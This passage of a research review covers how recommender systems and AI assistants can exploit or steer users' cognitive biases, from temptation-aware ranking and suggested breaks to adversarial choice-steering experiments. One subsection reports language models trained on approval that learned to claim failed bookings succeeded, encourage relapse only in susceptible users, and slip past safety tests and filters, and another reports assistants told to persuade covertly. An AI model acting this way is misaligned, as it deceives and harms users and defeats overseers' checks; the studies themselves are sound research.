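where the last term is the average enrichment of her outside options. Suppose that average is 2, and that the options' choice scores follow a bell curve centred on 4.4. If the standard deviation is 1, she picks the documentary 42 per cent of the time and the series 84 per cent of the time, which gives 4.9 for the documentary and 5.4 for the series. If it is 2, the chances are 46 and 69 per cent, and the documentary wins by 5.2 to 4.8. When her alternatives are harder to predict, the platform has more reason to gamble on the better item.

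### How the policy did in simulations

Anwar and colleagues ran the policy on their 1,000 artificial users for 75 rounds. The users saw random items in the first 25 rounds and 15 items picked by an algorithm in each of the other 50. The researchers compared their policy with ranking by enrichment alone, temptation alone, ratings and clicks, in two main scenarios. The platform's items were on average more enriching and less tempting than the 100 outside options in one scenario, and less enriching and more tempting in the other.

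Their policy gave users the most enrichment in both cases. When the platform had the better content, ranking by clicks or temptation gave users more enrichment than ranking by ratings or enrichment, for the same reason that the clip reel beat the documentary in the example above. When the outside options were better, ranking by either clicks or ratings drew people away from those options.

The policy's wins with perfect information were almost guaranteed, because the artificial users behaved as the theorem assumes. Its wins are more informative when it had to estimate enrichment and temptation from past choices and ratings, and when the researchers gave the items' values a lopsided distribution with more extremes.

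The policy also beat ranking by ratings and ranking by clicks over 50 rounds in the MovieLens test. But the researchers first fitted their own model to the film ratings, then treated the fitted values as the truth and had simulated viewers choose by the model's formula. The test shows that the policy copes with a realistic spread of film tastes if people choose according to the model, but whether they do is still an open question.

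The model also suits some platforms better than others. Anwar and colleagues have in mind services such as Netflix and YouTube, where the user picks from a set of options. In a feed of short posts, the user consumes a post almost as soon as she sees it, so she makes hardly any choice for the system to anticipate.

Showing a user a mix of items to learn her tastes can also leave her worse off. In the model of Besbes and colleagues, a platform can do this safely because each user picks the item that is best for her. If she can be tempted, a larger and more varied list is more likely to contain something that draws her away from that item.

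### When to offer nothing

Now suppose the user would otherwise be studying for an exam. Studying has an enrichment of 10 and a temptation of 1, which gives it a choice score of 4.6. If the platform offers the good series, which scores 5.4, she will watch it instead and lose 4 units of enrichment. If it offers the clip reel, she will lose 7. Offering the documentary does no harm because she will ignore it, so the platform should offer either the documentary or nothing.

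A platform rarely knows whether she would scroll or study on a given evening if it offered her nothing. The series gives her 6 either way, while offering nothing gives her 2 if she scrolls and 10 if she studies, so the series is better only if she is more likely to scroll than study. At even odds, both policies average 6. A platform that could tell the two kinds of evening apart would offer the series only when she would otherwise scroll, for an average of 8. Anwar and colleagues' estimation method would miss this gain because it uses only the average enrichment of outside options and assumes that enrichment is unrelated to how strongly those options attract her.

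Uğurel and Yabe test two rules for when a system should withhold a recommendation, using a simulated city in which 250 people choose leisure outings over 60 days. The utility of an outing is its enjoyment minus the cost of the trip. One rule recommends an outing only if it is at least 60 per cent likely to be worth the trip. The other limits expected regret, the gap in utility between the recommended outing and the best one available. If no outing passes, the system recommends nothing and people choose for themselves.

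| Policy | Mean utility per outing | Outings not worth the trip | People worse off than with no recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 0.052 | 41.5% | – |
| Standard recommender | 0.089 | 36.7% | 39.7% |
| 60 per cent rule | 0.231 | 24.8% | 32.2% |
| Regret limit | 0.242 | 22.8% | 31.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 17.6% | 27.8% |

The standard recommender raised average utility but left almost as many people worse off as better off. The two rules closed about half the gap between the standard recommender and one with perfect knowledge of preferences (the paper reports two-thirds, but its figures give about half). Even the recommender with perfect knowledge left more than a quarter of people worse off, partly because it did not account for the traffic its own recommendations caused.

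When Uğurel and Yabe required a 90 per cent chance of benefit, the system recommended nothing, so people lost the good suggestions along with the bad. The best regret limit was loose, set at the 95th percentile of the regret expected from the standard system. All the travellers were synthetic, so the size of the gains means little outside the simulation. But the trade-off probably carries over, since any filter strict enough to remove every bad suggestion will also remove some good ones.

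### Breaks for interest that runs down

The greedy theorem fails once viewing changes the viewer. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, study a user whose interest runs down with use and recovers with rest. They borrow a pair of equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. With some of the letters changed to avoid a clash with earlier ones, they are:

$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-a\,r+b\,z\,r(1-s),\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=g\,z(1-z)-d\,z\,r(1-s)$$

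The user turns to the app at rate *r*, and her interest, between 0 and 1, is *z*. The app answers a share *s* of her requests by suggesting a break instead of an item. Her habit of using the app fades at speed *a* without reinforcement, and good recommendations build it up with strength *b* as long as she is interested. Interest recovers at speed *g*, and viewing depletes it at speed *d*. Heavy use wears down interest, use then drops, and interest grows back, much like the cycle between predator and prey populations.

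Over time the swings settle down, and her rate of use approaches

$$r^{*}=\frac{g}{d}\cdot\frac{1}{1-s}\left(1-\frac{a/b}{1-s}\right)$$

or zero if this is negative. The share of breaks that makes it as large as possible is

$$s^{*}=\max\left(1-\frac{2a}{b},\,0\right)$$

Breaks therefore raise use only if *b* is more than twice *a*. Otherwise, her interest never falls low enough for a break to be worth the interruption. So the more compelling the recommendations are, the more breaks the app should suggest.

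If *b* is four times *a*, half of her requests should lead to a break. With *g* equal to *d*, this raises her rate of use from 0.75 to 1. But half of those requests bring her no item, so she watches 0.5 items per unit of time instead of 0.75. In these equations, breaks always reduce the number of items watched, even when they make her return more often. A firm that sells an advertisement with each item would lose revenue from these breaks. Whether she gains depends on what the missing items were worth to her, which the model does not include.

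Saig and Rosenfeld personalise the breaks. Their system tries several break rates on small groups, predicts how often each user would return at each rate, fits the curve above to those predictions, and uses it to choose the best break rate for that user. In a test on 1,000 users simulated from MovieLens ratings, engagement was 5.98 per cent higher than under a policy with no breaks, and within 0.8 per cent of what a system with full knowledge of the simulated users achieved.

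A much simpler rule, which suggests a break whenever use passes a threshold, achieved a gain of 5.74 per cent. But the researchers chose the threshold of 16 with hindsight, and at 14 the breaks reduced engagement. The complicated method's main advantage is that it finds a good setting without hindsight.

Saig and Rosenfeld argue that long-term engagement and wellbeing are tightly connected, but they optimise only engagement. Wellbeing can rise when engagement falls. In the two-self model of Kleinberg and colleagues, breaks in a very moreish feed helped the user by shortening her sessions. A platform that judged breaks by whether they lengthened sessions would have dropped them.

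### Novelty and policy regret

A related problem is that a user's response to an item depends on how often the system has already shown it. People often respond strongly to something new and less strongly once they are used to it, but they come to like some things more with repeated exposure.

Lindner, Heidari and Krause (2021), in *Addressing the Long-term Impact of ML Decisions via Policy Regret*, distinguish two measures of regret, the reward that a learning algorithm misses compared with some better course of action. External regret, the usual measure, takes the sequence of rewards as given and compares the algorithm with the single option that would have done best on it. Policy regret compares the algorithm with the best policy the system could have followed from the start, accounting for how each option would have changed under that policy.

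Suppose a clip series gets a response of 0.8 at first, which falls by 0.1 with each showing until it settles at 0.3. A podcast starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.1 each time until it settles at 0.7. A system that tries each once and then always repeats whichever got the higher response when last shown will stay with the clips forever, because even 0.3 is higher than the 0.2 it recorded for the podcast. Over 100 showings, the responses would total 31.5 for the clips alone and 68.5 for the podcast alone. But over the first five, they would total 3 for the clips and 2 for the podcast, so a short test would favour the clips.

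Lindner and colleagues propose an algorithm that is optimistic about every option. It first shows each option a few times. It then projects that a rising response will keep rising at its current pace up to the maximum of 1, and that a falling response will fall no further. It shows the option with the highest projected total. After two showings of each, the response to the clips has dropped to 0.7, so the algorithm projects 0.7 per showing from then on. The response to the podcast has climbed to 0.3 and is projected to reach 1, so over a long horizon the algorithm chooses the podcast. An option can't benefit from this optimism for long, because its projection falls as soon as the response stops improving.

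The algorithm's average policy regret per showing provably shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows, if there is no noise and each response rises at a diminishing pace before any fall. For noisy responses, an additional method finds the most favourable curve consistent with the data.

In a simulated recommender, each item had a fixed inherent value and a novelty that wore off. The algorithm beat six alternatives over long horizons but did worse than some of them over short ones, because its early experiments take time to improve its recommendations. It would also do poorly when users' responses fall and later recover, as interest in a sport might between seasons.

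The method corrects for an item's appeal only if that appeal fades. If the clip reel in the earlier example stayed as tempting on the hundredth showing as on the first, and the platform measured reward by the user's response, the algorithm would end up consistently recommending the reel.

### Changing how the user decides

The policies so far take the user's bias as fixed, but researchers on health apps have considered trying to change it. In *Modeling Mobile Health Users as Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2023), someone recovering from a shoulder injury decides each day whether to do her exercises. Each session is worth −1 because of the effort, and has a 0.6 chance of moving her one stage closer to recovery, which is worth 10. If she skips a session, she may drop out for good, which is worth 0. She plans correctly given her discount rate and beliefs, but either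 she discounts the future too heavily or she misjudges the chance that a session helps.

The table applies the researchers' formula to five users. The last column shows how far from recovery each user can be and still exercise without help.

| User | Discount factor | Believed chance that a session helps | Stages from recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farsighted | 0.9 | 0.6 | 4 |
| Overconfident | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3 |
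| Baseline | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Myopic | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Underconfident | 0.6 | 0.1 | never |

Even at the last stage, the underconfident user believes there is a 10 per cent chance of gaining 10, an expected gain of 1 that only just matches the effort of 1. The myopic user exercises at the last stage, but not one stage earlier. At that earlier stage, she values reaching the last stage at about 5.2, but multiplies this by 0.6 for the chance of getting there and by 0.1 for the delay. The result is 0.31, well below the effort.

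The app can intervene in four ways. It can make exercise less of an effort, for example by helping her plan when and how to start. It can make quitting less attractive by giving her a "streak" that she would lose. It can raise her discount factor by explaining how skipping today will affect her shoulder later. And it can raise her confidence by showing her graphs of her progress. Shin and colleagues assume that each effect lasts for one decision.

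They find that the best intervention depends on how far the user is from recovery. When she is close, the app should raise her discount factor or her confidence. When she is further away, it should change the effort required or the penalty for quitting, because the discount factor and confidence can't exceed 1, and raising them may not be enough. A stage takes 1.67 sessions on average, so six stages take 10 units of effort, which equals the value of recovery, and even a perfectly patient user with accurate beliefs would see no reason to start.

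A streak that is painful enough to break could make her start anyway. The app in this model earns 1 for every session she does and loses 1 for every session she skips, so pushing her can raise its reward even when she would judge, thinking patiently, that the goal isn't worth the effort. The reward counts what she does, like the engagement measures that platforms use.

Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues improve on this in *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (2024). Their app is rewarded when the user reaches her goal and penalised if she quits and each time it intervenes. It also has to learn what kind of user she is. They prove that its best policy has at most three stretches: one where the app does nothing because intervening can't help or isn't worth the penalty, one where it intervenes, and one where it does nothing because she manages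 alone.

Two users with the same bias can need different treatment. In one example, an app encourages two users to exercise, and both have a discount factor of 0.1. One finds exercise a heavy burden, so the app intervenes only at the last stage before the goal, by raising her discount factor. The other finds it a light burden, so the app starts intervening at the beginning, by making exercise easier, and does not intervene at the last stage.

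The app has to learn quickly because people give up on apps. A general-purpose learning method needed hundreds of attempts to do better than chance. Nofshin and colleagues instead had the app assume a simple model of the user, which let it personalise within a few attempts when that model was correct.

Neither health study tested its policy on people. Shin and colleagues describe theirs as a step towards user studies, and Nofshin and colleagues say that their user models are "not psychologically verified". There is more evidence for individual techniques. Both papers draw on behavioural research into methods that make people give more weight to the future, such as vividly imagining a future event. Showing that an app can pick the right technique for the right person at the right moment, and that the effect lasts, would need further evidence. Nofshin and colleagues leave out habituation, the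 well-documented tendency of repeated prompts to lose their effect.

The other policies in this section are at the same stage, with proofs and simulations behind them but no trial on real users.

### What happens when the user model is wrong

A designer who knows of a bias can accommodate it, work around it or try to train it away. Offering the series instead of the documentary accommodates the bias, because the series is the best choice for the user as she is. Offering the student nothing and scheduling breaks both work around the bias by removing the occasion for a bad choice. Raising a patient's discount factor is an attempt to train the bias away, at least for the moment. Each approach can fail if the designer has misjudged the user, though some errors are much easier to notice than others.

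A very small error can make accommodation fail. The user in the first example gives enrichment a weight of 0.4. If the platform estimates it at 0.42, it will calculate that the documentary just beats scrolling, offer it, and leave her with 2 instead of 6. The platform will detect the error, though, because she will keep turning the documentary down.

An error in the other direction can last for years. Suppose her real weight is 0.6, but the platform estimates it at 0.4. It offers the series and she accepts, as predicted. But at 0.6, the documentary has a choice score of 5.8, against 5.6 for the series and 3.6 for scrolling, so she would have chosen it and gained 9 instead of 6. The platform never detects the error, because it never offers her the documentary. Offering both would serve either user well, since the more easily tempted one would pick the series and the other would pick the documentary.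 The theorem gives no reason to offer both, because it assumes that the platform already knows which user it has.

Working around a user's bias goes wrong when the platform misjudges what she would do instead. If it offers nothing to someone it takes for a student, and she spends the evening scrolling elsewhere, she gets 2 instead of 6, and the platform may never find out. With breaks, the platform can at least see whether she comes back sooner.

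Attempts to train a bias away depend most on a correct diagnosis. Two stages from recovery, the myopic patient and the underconfident patient behave identically, since both skip their exercises. If the app treats the myopic patient for lack of confidence, she will still skip them even if it convinces her that every session is certain to work. If it treats the underconfident patient for impatience, no increase in her discount factor will get her to exercise, even at the last stage.

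Nofshin and colleagues measured how much such errors reduced their app's reward. The scores below are its reward after six attempts, compared with the best of five simpler methods. The scores are negative, so closer to zero is better.

| What the user model gets wrong | App, small error | Best simpler method, small error | App, large error | Best simpler method, large error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
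| Her discount factor varies at random | −7.75 | −15.83 | −20.7 | −21.19 |
| Her burden varies at random | −14.47 | −14.43 | −35.96 | −33.43 |
| Her distance from the goal | −21.18 | −15.62 | −35.8 | −24.52 |

The app did better than the simpler methods in 9 of 12 tests with small errors. With large errors, its advantage often shrank or disappeared. The worst mistake was misjudging how far the user was from her goal, which made the app do worse than simpler methods even when the error was small. The researchers left out simulated users who couldn't reach the goal even with the best possible help, and they tested only one kind of error at a time, while a real app would face several at once.

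None of these models accounts for a user who skips her exercises because a fully mobile shoulder isn't worth much to her. An app that assumes recovery is worth 10 to everyone will classify her as myopic and try to change her preference as if it were a bias. Nofshin and colleagues say that such apps should serve only people who already have the long-term goal, and must not change that goal. Asking her about her goal first would help, though her answer wouldn't show how much effort she thinks it deserves.

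Accurate information is a safer intervention than most, but it doesn't always produce more of the desired behaviour. An accurate progress graph would help the underconfident patient and do little for the myopic one. The overconfident patient, three stages from recovery, would learn that her sessions work less often than she thought and would stop exercising. Where she needs a push, Shin and colleagues' app raises her discount factor and leaves her overconfidence in place.

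## Can a system learn to exploit biases without being told to?

Shin and colleagues built their patients' biases into the user model of their exercise app. A recommendation policy can also learn to rely on a bias that nobody programmed in, as long as it is rewarded for some response and has enough freedom to try different recommendations and find what produces it.

### How an optimiser finds a bias

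Suppose a shopping app sells a five-dollar notebook and can display it beside a one-dollar notebook or an eleven-dollar one. The app tries each layout on 10,000 shoppers. When the notebook appears beside the one-dollar one, 600 people buy it. When it appears beside the eleven-dollar one, 900 do, so the app adopts that layout. The app records only layout numbers and purchases. Its code doesn't mention anchoring, and the engineers may never learn which layout it chose.

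Biases like this are easy to find because so many people share them. To learn that one shopper likes squared paper, the app needs data about that shopper, and what it learns helps little with the next one. Anchoring pushes most shoppers in the same direction, so the app can detect it by pooling everyone's purchases and then gain from it on every sale. The app can also exploit a stable bias for longer than the appeal of a novelty, which wears off.

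When its reward counts purchases and ignores regret, the optimiser can't distinguish sales that come from a bias from sales that come from real value. If a better notebook sold more copies, the app would find that too. It won't find every bias, because it can learn only about things it has varied. For example, if it always shows the same item beside the notebook, it can't learn how neighbouring items affect purchases.

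By 2022, one group had already trained a system to exploit weaknesses in human choice and tried it on people. Whether a system could learn to exploit biases without being told to was still largely a research question. In *BIASeD*, a theoretical paper on cognitive biases and AI, Gulati, Lozano and colleagues (2022) ask whether AI systems could learn to place decoys effectively.

### Steering people with a model of their choices

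In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) first trained a neural network, the user model, to predict people's next choices in a simple task, using records of people who had done the task under ordinary conditions. They then froze the model and used trial and error to train a second system, the adversary, to steer the model's choices. Training the adversary directly on people would have taken far too many attempts. Finally, they tested the adversary on people recruited online.

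In the main task, a participant chose 100 times between two squares and saw a smiling face when a choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would earn a reward. Its goal was to make the participant pick one particular square, the target, as often as possible. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't simply reward the target more often.

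| Task | People behind the user model | People tested | Result with the adversary | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | 70% of choices went to the target | 50% if people chose both equally |
| Press or hold back | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors | 9.5 errors with a random order |
| Trust game, adversary out for itself | 232 | 209 | Adversary earned more | Random repayments |
| Trust game, adversary out for fairness | 232 | 155 | Smaller gap in earnings | Random repayments |

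Simulations show how the adversary reached 70 per cent. It assigned rewards to the target early, until the simulated player was choosing it consistently, and then assigned rewards to the other square while the player was still choosing the target. Some simulated players tried the other square, found nothing and went straight back to the target. The adversary then put a reward on the square they had just left. Both squares were assigned equal rewards, but the player saw mostly those on the target.

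These tactics were specific to people, and the system learned them without being given a theory of how people choose. An adversary trained against a standard reward-learning algorithm drew 73.4 per cent of that algorithm's choices to the target, but only 58.1 per cent of the choices of the network that imitated humans. The adversary trained against that network drew only 55.2 per cent of the algorithm's choices to the target.

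In the second task, participants had to press a key when they saw a common shape and not press it when they saw a rare one. The adversary could only change the order of the 350 shapes, and it received no information about the participant's responses. It placed more of the rare shapes late in the session, when attention tends to slip, and participants made about a quarter more errors than with a random order. A system can therefore exploit a weakness that most people share without any information about the individual.

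The third task was a ten-round investment game. In each round the participant received 20 units and could pass some to the adversary. The experimenters tripled whatever she passed, and the adversary chose how much to return. When rewarded for its own earnings, the adversary began with generous repayments, cut them sharply once she trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. Dezfouli and colleagues then changed only the reward, so that the adversary lost points for any gap between the two players' total earnings. It still built trust early, but then used it to even out the earnings. For example, if she passed 10 units, the adversary received 30, and returning about a third left each of them with about 20.

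Some of the comparisons are loose. The 50 per cent figure for the two squares is what equal rewards would suggest and wasn't measured in a control group. In the second task, the people who saw the random order and those who faced the adversary were recruited in separate rounds. The researchers also set the adversary's goal and left only the method open, so the experiment doesn't show that a system would work against people without being given that goal. Rewarding watch time on a platform is much the same, since the operators choose the response they want and the optimiser finds a way to produce it.

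The two-square task came from a competition launched in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) to find out whether psychological principles or quantitative models are better at influencing choices. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) report the results from 3,521 participants in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. Their own entry, which they had designed by hand around the idea that people like regularity, won. It gave rewards for choosing the target in an orderly pattern with slowly lengthening gaps, and stopped the pattern whenever the participant chose the other square.

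This rule drew 69.8 per cent of choices to the target, almost exactly what the trained adversary had achieved with a different group of people. A clever psychologist can therefore do as well as the adversary, at least in this case. But because the adversary needed no psychologist, a platform's system could learn to exploit people even if its engineers never set out to.

Under the winning rule, participants who favoured one side also found fewer rewards, averaging 24.6 compared with 28 for those who divided their choices fairly evenly. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues point out that people who seldom tried the other side often found nothing when they did, which seemed to confirm that it was worse. A viewer who rarely leaves her usual feed could conclude for the same reason that the alternatives are worse.

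### Language models trained for approval

A recommender usually picks from a stock of existing items, while a language model can write a new message for each person. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what a language model learns when its reward is the user's approval, such as a thumbs-up. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. The model being studied had already been through safety training, and at first it behaved well almost all the time. After each round of conversations, the researchers retrained it on the replies that received especially good or bad ratings.

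The experiments used four kinds of conversation. In one, a user tempted by a harmful habit talked to a chatbot as if to a therapist, and approved of replies that supported the temptation. In the second, a user wondered whether to try something harmful for the first time. The third involved political questions. In the fourth, the chatbot had to make a booking with a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the failure.

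Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users' harmful habits, playing down the risks of new ones, and agreeing with extreme political views. It also told users that failed bookings had gone through. The false booking confirmations don't exploit a cognitive bias, since anyone who can't see an error may be deceived about it. The other three behaviours depend more on the user's psychology, and Williams and colleagues name short-sightedness and a taste for validation among the reasons real people might reward bad advice.

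Most people presumably wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging a relapse, so the researchers also tested a population in which only a few would. The trained model still encouraged susceptible users to relapse when they made up just 2 per cent of all users, and it gave everyone else appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart by cues in their background descriptions. In the main version, these cues suggested that a user was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but less obvious cues also produced the effect.

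An invented example shows why such a small minority is enough. Of 1,000 users, 20 are susceptible. A careful reply pleases 80 per cent of ordinary users and 20 per cent of susceptible ones, while an encouraging reply pleases 10 per cent and 90 per cent respectively. Giving everyone careful replies gets 788 approvals, and giving everyone encouraging replies gets 116. Giving careful replies to the 980 ordinary users and encouraging ones to the 20 susceptible users gets 802. Once the model can tell the groups apart, it can harm susceptible users without losing approval from the rest. Training will favour this however small the susceptible group is, provided the group appears often enough in the data.

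Williams and colleagues tried two remedies:

- They mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training. Even when these made up as much as three-quarters of the data, harmful behaviour fell little, though the model scored better on safety tests.
- They had another language model remove problematic conversations before each round of training. This often helped. In the booking conversations, though, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking at all, which is harder to catch.

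Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's. The model's written reasoning was not much help either, because it nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user.

How far these results apply to real users depends on how realistic the simulated users were. The researchers gave the simulated users the weakness that the models then learned to exploit, and they concede that one of their settings, the advice on trying something harmful, was unrealistic. The models were small, and the training accounted for only the next one or two exchanges. With horizons of up to ten, training became unstable and produced no clear increase in harm. Williams and colleagues do cite one study that found a milder failure with real people. In that study, by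 Wen and colleagues (2024), training on human ratings led language models to mislead the raters about whether answers were correct.

### Predicting one person's biased choice

Dezfouli and colleagues needed hundreds of people's records for each task. If a general-purpose language model could already predict how a particular person would err, a system could skip collecting those records. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, tested this with 1,648 people. Each participant talked with a chatbot and then made a choice in one of six classic problems. Three of the problems tested the framing effect, in which the wording of the options changes the choice, and three tested status quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are.

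Given participants' demographic details and the chat, GPT-4.1 predicted between 48 and 76 per cent of their choices correctly, depending on the problem. Guessing between two options would get about half right. The chat seemed to help with two problems, raising accuracy from 62 to 76 per cent on an investment decision and from 47 to 63 per cent on a choice between car and public transport. But accuracy hardly changed when Pilli and Nallur replaced everything the participants had written with random text. The model was evidently using the structure of the conversation to predict how people tend to answer after such a chat, with little information about the individual participant.

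It also overstated some biases. In the transport problem, after a simple chat, the wording affected simulated participants about ten times as much as real ones. GPT-5, a newer model, was worse than GPT-4.1 at reproducing which problems produced a bias. A system trained against such a user model would learn to exploit exaggerated biases and do less well with real people. Dezfouli and colleagues saw a mild version of this. Their adversary drew 76.4 per cent of simulated humans' choices to the target, and 70 per cent of real people's.

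This is weak evidence that language models can infer an individual's biases, but the test gave them little information because the chats were short and deliberately about unrelated subjects. A platform with years of someone's choices is much better placed to infer them, and the rearranged shapes in the attention task suggest that it may not need to predict individuals.

The human half of the experiment may matter more for recommenders. Half of the participants had a demanding chat before the decision, with comparisons to work out and details to remember. In two of the three framing problems, this made the framing effect much stronger (from 0.21 to 0.73 and from 0.23 to 0.57 on a standard effect-size scale). The demanding chat made no difference to status quo bias. So an assistant can influence how biased a user is by the time she chooses, and a system rewarded for her choice could learn to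 tire her with conversation, just as the shopping app learned to use the expensive neighbour. Pilli and Nallur didn't train a system to do this.

### Assistants that recommend

The best randomised evidence on steering comes from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495. A random fifth of the books counted as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to an assistant running on one of five leading language models.

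| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant that listed them first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

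The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were in fact promoted. Participants who noticed nothing scored zero. Placing books first made little difference, so position bias contributed little. The warning and labels had no clear effect, since the difference between 61.2 and 55.5 per cent was not statistically significant. Results were similar across the five models.

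The researchers told the assistants to persuade but let them choose how. Nearly all of them praised the sponsored books, but the best predictor of success was playing down the other books, with caveats or short, flat descriptions. This is a correlation, because the assistants chose their tactics in each conversation.

The readers may not have been biased. Taking an adviser's caveat seriously is sensible if advisers are usually honest, and in that case the fault lies with the assistant. The readers may not have ended up with worse books either. When Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar in place of the book, between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Once the sponsorship was revealed, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups that had faced persuasion. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction.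 But most people in every group preferred the dollar, so the test gives little evidence of how well the books suited them.

A conversational system can also steer a user's choice through the questions it asks before recommending anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested a simulated shopping agent on 40 cases, in 16 of which the sponsored product was the best one. The agent chose the sponsored product in 40 per cent of cases after neutral questions and in 70 per cent after one-sided questions, which made 12 of the 40 choices worse. No choice changed in a third version, where the prompt only mentioned the platform's incentive. All the shoppers were synthetic, and the paper does not claim that people would respond the same way.

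Language models can also influence people's decisions without being asked to. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026), 162 people who reported medical training answered exam questions, read an analysis by one of eight language models, and could then change their answers. Accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 per cent, but on average across the models, 2.81 per cent of answers went from right to wrong. Participants who started with the right answer abandoned it 10.3 per cent of the time when the model's answer was wrong and 5.6 per cent of the time when the model's answer was right. One participant gave up a right answer after focusing on a phrase in the analysis that seemed to support a different one.

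Cheng and colleagues link these reversals to anchoring, deference to authority and fear of loss, based on the participants' own explanations. No comparison group reconsidered the question without seeing an analysis, so some people might have changed their minds just from looking at it again. Still, wording that nobody designed to persuade does seem to change some decisions. If a platform rewarded the model for one of those decisions, training would favour whichever wordings happened to produce it.

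### From short tasks to live platforms

The experiments on people show that systems can steer choices towards a target someone has set. The simulations with user feedback show that a system can become manipulative when its only target is approval. No study here let a system learn from real users' responses and then checked whether it had learned to exploit their biases.

Short tasks probably exaggerate, in some respects, what a recommender could do. The participants had no reason to prefer one coloured square to another, stood to win about a cent per choice, and couldn't go elsewhere. People have firm tastes in films and friends, and they can close the app. Effects on behaviour also tend to shrink outside controlled settings. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues found an effect of 1.16 standard deviations for their own rule, but they cite an analysis of many studies of "nudges" (small changes in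 how a choice is presented) that put the average effect at 0.04 after allowing for unpublished failures.

In other respects, the danger is greater on a large platform than in these tasks. Dezfouli and colleagues had to train their system on a model that imitated people, whereas a platform gets millions of real responses a day and can use them to correct its user model. It can also interact with each person over far more than 100 choices. Most deployed recommenders look only a short way ahead, but they can still exploit biases when doing so brings an immediate reward, as with present bias.

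A platform could settle much of this with its own experiments, but not with the ones it usually runs. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) points out that counting purchase decisions in logs answers a different question from comparing people assigned to different conditions. A log can record that someone bought what the assistant suggested, but she might have bought it anyway.

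Random assignment solves that problem, and platforms use it constantly. It shows that a policy raises viewing, but not how. To test whether a bias is responsible, the platform would have to weaken the bias and keep the content the same. For present bias, it could let a random half of users choose tonight's videos at noon, from the same selection the policy would offer at midnight. If the policy's advantage over a simpler one disappears for that half, much of its gain depended on when users chose. The platform would also need a measure of how users later judged the extra viewing, one that it hadn't used in training.

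It would also have to look beyond averages. Suppose a new policy raises the share of sessions that people regret from 20 to 60 per cent among 2 per cent of users, and has no effect on the rest. The overall share rises from 20 to 20.8 per cent. With one answer per user, the platform would need about 40,000 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise, and a manager who saw it might well dismiss it as small. If the platform could identify the affected users beforehand, about 25 in each group would be enough. A policy that has learned to treat those users differently already contains the information needed to find them, so the platform should start with the people whose recommendations have changed most.

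## What happens when recommendations change what users want?

The biases in these experiments existed before the system found them, but recommendations can also change what users want. Someone who watches a few chess videos because they appear in the feed may later search for chess. How readily a recommendation policy causes such changes depends partly on how far into the future it counts rewards.

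### Why four steps differ from two

Suppose a feed has two topics. A user's response to topic A is always 0.6. Her response to topic B starts at 0.4 and rises by 0.2 each time she sees it, up to 1.

| Steps counted | Total if the feed always shows A | Total if it always shows B | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | A |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | A |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | Either |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.8 | B |
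| 10 | 6.0 | 8.8 | B |

Mixing the topics never earns a higher total than showing only A or only B, whichever is better. Compared with showing A, the first showing of B loses 0.2, the second breaks even, the third gains 0.2, and every later one gains 0.4. A policy that maximises total reward over one or two steps therefore shows A, while one that does so over four or more steps shows B throughout, even though the user initially preferred A. If the policy discounts later rewards instead of stopping at a fixed step, it switches to B once its discount factor exceeds about 0.54, and a factor of 0.9 is far above that threshold.

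The arithmetic was the same in the podcast example from the discussion of Lindner and colleagues, where the patient policy looked plainly better. Here, B could be the cello or conspiracy theories, and the numbers would be identical. The policy's later rewards come from a taste it helped create, so we can't use those rewards to judge whether creating the taste was good for her. Choosing a planning horizon can't settle which shifts are wrong, because that is an ethical question.

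### Three accounts of how tastes move

Psychologists have described several ways that experience changes what people like. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) writes three of them as formulas for a recommender. It describes each item by a list of numbers, *c*, such as how much sport and politics the item contains, and the user's tastes by a matching list, θ. To get the user's rating of an item, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry, sums the results, and adds random noise.

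Under mere exposure, each showing moves her tastes a fixed fraction κ of the way towards the item, whether or not she enjoyed it:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\kappa\,(c_t-\theta_t)$$

Suppose a user's taste for sport is −0.5, the feed keeps showing her items that score 1 for sport, and κ is 0.1. Her taste rises to −0.35 after one showing and to 0.02 after four, so she no longer dislikes sport.

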